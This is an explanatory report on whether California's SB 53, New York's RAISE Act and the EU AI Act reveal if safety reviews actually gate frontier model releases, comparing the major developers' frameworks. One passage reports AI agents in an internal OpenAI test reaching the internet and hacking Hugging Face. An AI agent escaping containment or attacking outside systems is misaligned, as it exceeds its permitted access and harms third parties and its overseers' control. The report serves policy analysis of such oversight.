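# Whether AI transparency laws reveal if safety review controlled a model's release

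## What a binding safety review is, and which launches the laws cover

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage the risk of severe harm. The state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The EU's rules are in its AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Both state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the laws list, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

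Large developers were testing their models for such dangers, and publishing policies about the tests, before any of these laws applied. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a bad result would have delayed or stopped a launch. The laws do not address that question directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the companies' claims. These disclosures can also help outsiders work out whether a safety review controlled a release.

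### A review that can stop a launch

A safety gate is a safety review that a model must pass before release. The developer sets the test and its pass mark in advance, so nobody can adjust them to fit the score. A named person or body decides whether the model has passed. If it fails, the developer either withholds it or releases it only after adding safeguards and testing again.

A hypothetical developer has the following policy. If a model gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until its safeguards have withstood four weeks of attack by outside experts, and the chief scientist decides whether they have. This policy is a gate, and it needs all three of its parts. Without the four-week standard, the chief scientist could call any result a pass. Without the chief scientist, nobody is responsible for the decision, and a launch can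 go ahead simply because no one objected. Without the promise to hold the model back, the testing is only research, and the company can release the model whatever the results. Many corporate statements commit to no more than this, for example by saying that test results "inform" the release decision.

A safety review can be binding even if it has never stopped a launch. If every model so far has passed, the developer's launch history looks the same as that of a company that would have ignored a failure, so it proves little about whether the review is binding.

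The EU Code comes closest to requiring that a model's release depend on a safety review. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to write down criteria for acceptable risk, assign responsibility for managing it, and proceed with development and release only if they find the risks acceptable. However, developers write their own criteria, which can be lenient. California and New York require less. A large developer there must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The framework need not make release depend on that review, but if it does, the developer is legally bound by it.

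### Four failures, and how they could come to light

Suppose the invented developer launches a model and its gate has not worked. There are four possibilities.

- No review took place. The company never ran the weapons test, perhaps because it classed the model as a minor update.
- The review was unfinished at launch. The outside experts had used ten days of their four weeks when the model went on sale.
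- The company overrode a negative finding. The experts broke the safeguards, the chief scientist recorded a fail, and the chief executive released the model anyway.
- The company changed the rule so that the model passed. It cut the four weeks to one, or redefined "substantial help", and the model went through with its paperwork in order.

"Override" means any decision to release a model despite a negative or unfinished review, including in both the ten-day case and the chief executive's. The changed rule is the hardest of the four to judge, because developers have good reasons to revise their tests as models and methods improve. A change counts as a failure when the model would have failed under the old rule and the company changed the rule so that it would pass. Fixing the model and testing it again under the same rule is not a failure, because a binding review is meant to lead to such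 fixes.

Evidence of this can reach people outside the company in three ways. The first is through public documents, which are the framework and the transparency report that both states require by the time a developer releases a new model. The second is through confidential filings. In the EU, these include the Model Report that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In the states, they include reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The third is through evidence that authorities demand or get from insiders, such as company records or an employee's account. California protects certain employees who come forward, but the RAISE Act has no such provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

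Public disclosures reveal some failures more readily than others. A missing review should show up as a gap in the transparency report, since a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. An unfinished review is easier to hide, because neither state requires developers to disclose when they ran the tests. A changed rule should become public, because the developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But a model could launch under the new rule before anyone outside the company has read it.

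An overridden finding is the least likely to become public. The company writes the summary, and the states do not require it to disclose what the reviewers recommended or who disagreed. Leaving out a failed test could break the ban on materially misleading statements, but readers could not detect the omission. For this failure, outsiders mostly depend on filings they cannot see and on people inside the company.

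### How disclosure replaced prohibition

Legislators in both states first proposed stronger bills. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced *SB 1047* (California Legislature), which would have barred developers from offering a covered model for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, the bill would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch.

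Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He then convened a working group, which published its recommendations in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch, and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety.

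The veto message does not explain the difference between the two bills very well. SB 53 also uses computing power to determine which models it covers, and it adds a revenue test that further limits who must meet its main duties. It leaves out the earlier bill's rule against releasing a dangerous model.

The argument over the SB 1047 veto reopened in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in an internal OpenAI test reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. That may be right, but it would have to be through the bill's other duties, because its release prohibition made an exception for evaluating a model. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

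New York got further, since its prohibition passed the legislature and the governor signed it. The 2025 text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail, make senior staff responsible for compliance, and record tests and results fully enough for a third party to repeat the procedure. Together, those provisions come close to a statutory safety gate, although the law leaves courts to interpret "unreasonable risk" instead of fixing a threshold in advance.

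The prohibition did not last. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she issued a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and announced that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. She signed them on March 27, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. AGORA dates the original act's enactment to December 19, 2025, and the act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, so on its own terms it had been in force for about a week when she signed the changes. The amendments moved the start to January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that follows California's almost word for word. The new article drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases,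 the duty to designate senior staff, and the duty to keep replicable test records.

Secondary sources are unreliable on this point. Morrison Foerster lists three changes (a new definition of large developers, lower penalties and a later start) but doesn't mention that the ban was removed. AGORA still summarises the act as prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks, though only the 2025 version did that.

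The final New York text keeps one restriction on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety.

### Which developers and which launches

Both states apply their laws to a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (individual arithmetic steps), including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Only a "large frontier developer" must publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar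 year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the New York law doesn't cover companies that only use or build on someone else's model, and California's definition is the same.

The EU's training threshold is a tenth of the American one. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The presumption does not depend on revenue, and a developer can contest it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

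These numbers may change. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the state's definitions. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration for large developers is already open. The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

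The laws also differ on what counts as a launch. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. New York now uses the same wording. Its 2025 text also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation, so the old prohibition would have covered some models used only inside the company. The EU's AI Act covers "placing on the market", which it defines as first making a model available on the Union market. This means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

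### One launch in three places

Suppose the invented developer had $3 billion in revenue in 2026, has signed the EU Code, and has trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model in January 2027. An outside laboratory tests it in February. On March 1 the company begins selling access to it to customers in Los Angeles, New York and Paris.

The January use is not a deployment in either state, though the company must send state officials a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The February test is not a deployment either, because its main purpose is evaluation. The sales on March 1 trigger the launch duties everywhere. If the company had let a single business customer start using the model in mid-February, the duties in the states would have begun then, because neither state's law sets a minimum number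 of users.

| | In place before March 1 | Due by March 1 | What could legally block the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A published framework that the company follows | A public transparency report, including summaries of risk assessments and their results | No general ban on unsafe releases; the company must keep to any gate in its own framework |
| New York | The same, plus a disclosure statement on file and the company's share of costs paid | The same public report | The same, plus a missing statement or payment |
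| EU | A framework confirmed at least two weeks earlier, and a full risk assessment | A confidential Model Report to the AI Office | The company's commitment to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |

Small changes to the example would change what the company has to publish. If the model had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would fall outside both state laws but remain under the EU presumption. If the company instead had $400 million in revenue, it would still owe California and New York a transparency report, but the report would only have to give its website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The company would not have to publish a framework or any account of its risk assessments, so the public documents could not show whether a binding safety review existed.

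It is less clear which updates the laws cover. The state duties apply to a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but neither law defines the phrase. A large developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. If it sets a high threshold, it can release a much more capable version as an update without a new report.

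## How to find the release decision in a published framework

The first place to look for a safety gate is the framework in which a large developer explains what counts as a new model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, available online at Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only two of the ten directly concern who can stop a launch, and neither requires the developer to give anyone that power.

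### What the states require a developer to describe

Item (4) on the list is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The developer doesn't have to give its safety findings any particular weight in that decision. Item (9) covers "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which concerns whether staff follow whatever procedures the company has set.

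The invented developer could write: "Before each launch, the chief executive reads the risk assessments and considers whether our safeguards are adequate. Our lawyers confirm once a year that this has happened." Those two sentences appear to satisfy both items, but the chief executive could still release a model that had failed every test.

New York's wording is slightly stricter. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the RAISE Act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. A New York official could fairly object that two sentences are not detailed, but a long description of a weak procedure would still pass. The DFS office, which administers the act, can write rules to implement it and may settle how much detail is enough.

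### How a written veto becomes a legal duty

The requirement to "implement" and "comply with" the framework strengthens safety gates more than either item does. Suppose the invented developer's framework prohibits launching a model until the chief scientist has recorded a pass. If the chief scientist records a fail and the chief executive launches the model anyway, the company has broken the law by not complying with its own framework.

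If the framework instead provides that the chief executive "may approve a launch after considering the chief scientist's recommendation", the company has complied, even though the model, the test result and the launch are the same. Overriding the review breaches the duty to comply only if the developer's own framework forbids it. A reader therefore has to know both whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework allowed the company to override the review.

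The same section of the law also bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The section does not require it to keep the minutes or sign-offs of a release decision.

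All this applies to the frontier AI framework, but some companies have more than one safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to cover its obligations under California's law and the EU Code, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic made a similar split shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If a promise appears only in a voluntary policy, the duty to comply does not cover it. The company could still break the law by misdescribing what it does, because the ban on misleading statements also covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general.

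### Five questions, and how the companies answer them

Once a reader has the right document, five questions will usually show whether it contains a gate.

1. What result blocks release? The text should tie the launch to a condition, with words such as "only if" or "not unless".
2. Who decides whether the model has met the condition? The answer should be a post or a committee, not just "the company".
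3. Who can overrule that decision? If the safety reviewers only give advice, whoever receives the advice can overrule them.
4. What exceptions are there? They might cover rivals' models, limited releases or use inside the company.
5. What record does the company keep? A written decision with reasons gives an investigator something to ask for later.

xAI and OpenAI have the firmest wording on what blocks release. xAI (2026), in the framework that took effect on June 30, undertakes to proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". It calls its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that sufficiently reduce it.

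California required neither sentence. Both companies were also writing with the EU Code in mind, which calls for a formal decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI uses the same document for California, so it now has to keep its commitment there anyway. The same should be true of xAI, since xAI (2025) presented the previous version of its framework as its SB 53 document.

Much then depends on what "acceptable" means. OpenAI and xAI use the same two sentences, word for word, to explain that they consider the scale and probability of harm in light of their safeguards, then review "risk tiers" and add safety margins. Anthropic's compliance framework contains very similar language, judging by the quotations in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Because the wording is so widely shared,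 a reader learns little about a particular company from it.

OpenAI's tiers are fairly concrete. For example, a model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But OpenAI does not tie release decisions to tiers, so it can launch a top-tier model if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI also sets some test scores in advance. If a model reaches them, it may have entered a new tier, and the company then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". On manipulation campaigns, OpenAI sets almost no conditions for release because it thinks that monitoring after launch may work better than testing before it.

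Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks first define what makes a model dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm, with alert thresholds slightly below them. When a model crosses a critical level, the company supplements its tests with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is under control. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version 2, April 2026) rates a model "High" if deploying it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome". For cyberattacks, Meta bases the rating partly on benchmark scores, and a model that scores below the cut-off on a simple set of challenges is rated moderate or lower. Meta discloses no cut-off for chemical and biological weapons, so outsiders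 can check much less about those ratings.

The companies are less clear about who decides. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which recommends safeguards and, as OpenAI explained when it updated its *Preparedness Framework*, advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Leadership can therefore overrule the people who review the evidence, and only the board committee can stop leadership. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group. In the release rule of its legal framework, OpenAI writes only that a model "may be approved", without naming the approver.

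Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision together. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. They report their decision afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger to what other companies' models already pose. Requiring further approval in that case is sensible, but the requirement is in the voluntary policy.

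Google DeepMind is the least clear about who decides whether to release a model. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". xAI's release rule identifies the decision-maker only as "xAI", without specifying a person or group within the company.

Competition is the most important exception. Fortune (2025) reported that after an update in April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The release rule in OpenAI's newer legal framework has no such exception, but it does not prevent the company from considering rivals when it judges what is acceptable. xAI can limit a model's full functions to trusted partners and government agencies, which it treats as a way to make the risk acceptable. The same review can therefore lead to a full launch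 for some customers and a restricted one for others.

OpenAI goes furthest in keeping records. It documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. If OpenAI launched a covered model without such a document, it would have broken its own framework. xAI commits to documenting the results of its assessments. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

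In the table, a dash means that the wording discussed above does not settle the point, though another part of the document may.

| Document | What the company checks before release | Who decides, and who can overrule | Exceptions | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk must not exceed "acceptable risk levels" | — | None in the release rule | Written justification for each model |
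| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | At "High" capability, no launch until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Leadership, which can reject its advisers' view; a board committee can delay a release | A rival's similar model | Reports on safeguards |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Safety arguments required for each capability tier | — | Mainly covers models released outside the company | — |
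| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Promises to delay in two scenarios about competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve some cases | One promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Safety case once a model crosses a critical level | Unclear who can halt a launch without the executives | — | Safety case |
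| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Rating of moderate, high or critical risk | — | — | — |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | Each risk and the overall risk must be "acceptable" | "xAI" | Full functions for trusted parties only | Documented results |

Frameworks can improve quickly. The Future of Life Institute graded xAI on a document from August 2025 and found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and four weeks later xAI had such a procedure in writing. The framework cannot show whether xAI follows it.

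### The 30-day notice

A large developer has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days in both states to publish the change and a justification. Neither state's framework provisions define a material change or set a standard for the justification. They also don't require the company to mark what it changed or keep the old version online, so anyone who follows these companies should save dated copies.

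Suppose the invented developer cuts its four-week test to one week on April 1, launches a model on April 8 and publishes the new framework on April 30. It has met the deadline, but for three weeks after the launch, the published framework still required a four-week test that the model had not passed.

The statute does not specify which version the company had to follow in the meantime. A prosecutor could argue that it was the published one, since the law requires a developer to publish the framework it complies with. The company could reply that allowing 30 days to publish a change would make little sense if the change had no effect until it was published. Its defense would be weaker if it had announced on April 8 that the launch followed its published framework, because that statement would be false.

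The notice is most useful to a reader who has both versions of the framework and the launch date. If the model would have failed the old test and the change came shortly before launch, the developer needs to explain why the old test was wrong, not just say that the new one is more practical.

Readers could do some of this before SB 53, but it took more work. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, which concerned ASL-4, its name for a future level of safeguards. Anthropic's page of past versions did not explicitly highlight the change, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from that page to find it. If a developer made a similar change to a framework required by SB 53, and the change counted as material, it would now have to publish a conspicuous notice with its reasons.

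### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew the industry's best-known commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment had applied whether or not its rivals did the same. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective February 24, separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

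Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first case, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

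For models below that level, Anthropic still promises safeguards, such as maintaining or improving its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. But it has dropped its general promise to stop if the safeguards are not good enough. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company has that freedom, and the clarification gives outsiders nothing to check.

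Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue.

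Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the weakening of pause pledges across the industry as a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse its change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, was more sympathetic. It argued that honesty about constraints was better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

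GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worthless, and that the public is better off knowing. But the old promise was useful even if Anthropic might have broken it, because a breach would have been visible and embarrassing, and Anthropic now has much less to breach. The evidence on GovAI's worry is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges, but OpenAI's exception for rivals' models dates from April 2025, well before Anthropic's rewrite.

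Readers of the notice could learn which commitment Anthropic had dropped and why, but it was harder to find out exactly what had changed. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and links to an explanation elsewhere. Anthropic's list of versions includes a marked-up comparison for each of the smaller updates in 2026 but none for version 3.0, which the company called a "comprehensive rewrite".

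Readers also could not tell from the notice whether a model was about to fail the old rule. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its view that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross an important threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. On that evidence, no released model needed the change to pass. But Anthropic could see that it was approaching the threshold, and it relaxed the consequences before reaching it. It may have honestly changed its mind about what one company can achieve alone, or it may have expected its own rule to become burdensome.

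Anthropic does not classify its Responsible Scaling Policy as its SB 53 framework, so under that classification none of this triggered California's notice duty. The public learned of the change because Anthropic chose to publish it. Anthropic now promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than the law's notice requirement.

Someone could challenge the classification, because the RAISE Act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the voluntary policy rather well. Anthropic would presumably answer that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" for far more extreme harms than the statutes do. If that answer holds, a company can keep its most demanding promises outside the document that the law protects. When Anthropic introduced its compliance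 framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but the law did not ensure this for the commitment that people cared about most.

### Does the duty to comply reward vagueness?

If a law holds companies to whatever commitments they write down, they have a reason to write down few. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), pointed out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A developer could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop any commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". ARI contrasted this with the RAISE Act, which at the time still included a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

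No large developer has been as brazen as ARI's example, but the incentive is real, as Anthropic's history shows. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had replaced some of the tests that the policy listed. Outsiders could recognize these as lapses only because the rules were so specific. Anthropic concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and more flexibility, and lengthened the interval to six months. If the original rules had been in an SB 53 framework, finishing a test three days late could have breached state law, so a lawyer drafting the next version would replace "every three months" with "regularly".

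There is also a good case for flexibility. Anthropic had found that the three-month interval led its staff to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly, so the precise rule was probably making the testing worse. A legislature would have taken far longer to correct it. *SB 53*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Governor Newsom's statement when he vetoed SB 1047 that regulation of AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published in November 2026, says that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones leave people exposed. It therefore favours SB 53's mix of company-designed practices and government checks, and adds that the companies hold much of the technical expertise.

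This approach came from Newsom's working group, whose report is not independent of Carnegie's. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, helped lead the working group and co-wrote the Carnegie report. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the two reports should be counted as one source for it.

Both sides would presumably agree that flexible rules are inadequate without verification. The working group itself wrote, in a passage that ARI quotes, that transparency alone is insufficient and "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". ARI objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to do this. The Carnegie paper says the law does empower government bodies to check, but also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

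However, even an auditor with full access produces no useful finding by confirming that a company "considered" its test results, because the term is too vague. The case for flexibility is strongest for tests and thresholds, which go out of date as models improve. It is much weaker for the other things a reader needs to find in a framework, such as who signs off a launch, who can overrule that person and what the company writes down, because these do not depend on the state of the science. A state could require companies to answer those questions plainly without prescribing any tests. New York's office could try to do so through its rulemaking power, and the Carnegie paper lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

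## How to check a launch against its transparency report

A developer's framework describes what the developer will do before a launch, and its transparency report, due no later than the model's release, describes what it did. An outsider can compare the two without anyone's cooperation, and sometimes the comparison shows that the company broke a promise.

### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise four things, which the California Legislature lists in section 22757.12(c):

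- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, done under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework" for that model

New York's list is the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The last item is the most useful for finding a safety gate. If the invented developer's framework requires the chief scientist to record a pass, the report should mention this as a step taken under the framework. A company whose framework requires no sign-off has no such step to report.

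The law doesn't otherwise require a developer to disclose when the safety review ended, who approved the launch, whether anyone objected or what the reviewers recommended. It does require the release date, so a reader always has that date but often doesn't know when the review ended.

The law also sets no minimum level of detail. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures, and the final text only encourages developers to match industry best practice. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". That slightly understates the transparency report, which also discloses facts about the past, such as test results and completed steps. A company can be caught misstating these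 facts, although nobody has to verify them before publication.

A developer may put all this in a system card, its own longer report on a model's tests and safeguards. The law doesn't require the developer to mark the passages that meet the legal duty, so a reader may have to search the card for them. OpenAI's terminology makes this harder. In its legal framework, OpenAI treats "Transparency Reports" as California's name for its Model Reports, which go confidentially to the AI Office under the EU Code. OpenAI says it also publishes details in system cards. Unless a company points to another public document, the system card is the one to check.

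### The procedure

1. Save the framework that was in force on launch day and the system card as it appeared that day. Either may change later, and *Silent Revision* (2026) is devoted to measuring undisclosed changes in safety frameworks.
2. List every promise in the framework that applies to this launch, and write each as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Outside experts test the safeguards for four weeks" qualifies. "We take a rigorous approach to testing" does not.
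3. Find the evidence for each promise in the system card. Note whether the company reports something it did, or only describes its usual practice.
4. Compare dates and versions. When did the testing end, and did the testers have the model that the company released or an earlier one?
5. Write down what is missing, and separate what the law required the company to publish from what would merely have been helpful.

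Suppose the invented developer launches its model on March 1, 2027, and writes in the system card: "Outside experts attacked our safeguards throughout February, and we concluded that the model was ready." February 2027 has 28 days, so the company kept its four-week promise only if the experts worked from the first day of the month through the last, which would have left the chief scientist a few hours to decide. The reader should ask for the start date. "We concluded" also leaves unclear whether the chief scientist recorded a pass. This omission is more serious because the framework required that step and the law requires a summary of such steps.

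Promises with numbers are the easiest to check. In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the reply is typical of these disputes, because a company whose model has plainly failed a precise rule can only argue that the rule did not cover that model.

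### When an update needs its own report

Companies can make the same argument about updates, because the duty to publish applies only to a new or "substantially modified" model. Each large developer explains in its framework which changes it considers substantial, and a reader should check that explanation before deciding that a report is missing.

OpenAI's legal framework lists events that may lead the company to run lighter evaluations, including the release of an updated model, and others that lead it to update its Model Report for the EU. It doesn't state which of these events would also require a new public report in California. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is more helpful because it includes incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but that passage covers when OpenAI must test a model, not when it must publish a report.

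Google's February 12, 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode shows why this check can be difficult. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about them, Google answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, users had access to a frontier model for seven days before it had its own report.

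That inference is plausible but unproven, because a company can also raise a score by letting the same model work longer on each problem. If Google had done only that, it could argue that it had not modified the model, even though its customers had a much more capable product. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's training, but does not mention extra computing time during use. An outsider can record the jump in scores and the date of the next model card, but needs the company's records to learn which model was running.

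### How complete the reports are

The closest published measurements assess something slightly different from compliance with SB 53. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published by the research center Stanford CRFM, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM got 95 points out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, were in the middle. The index suggests that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. It covers transparency in general, so IBM's score is no evidence that IBM has a binding safety review.

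*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores grade what companies promise, so a company with a low score may still do everything in its framework. Its transparency report will be easy to reconcile with the framework because the framework promises so little.

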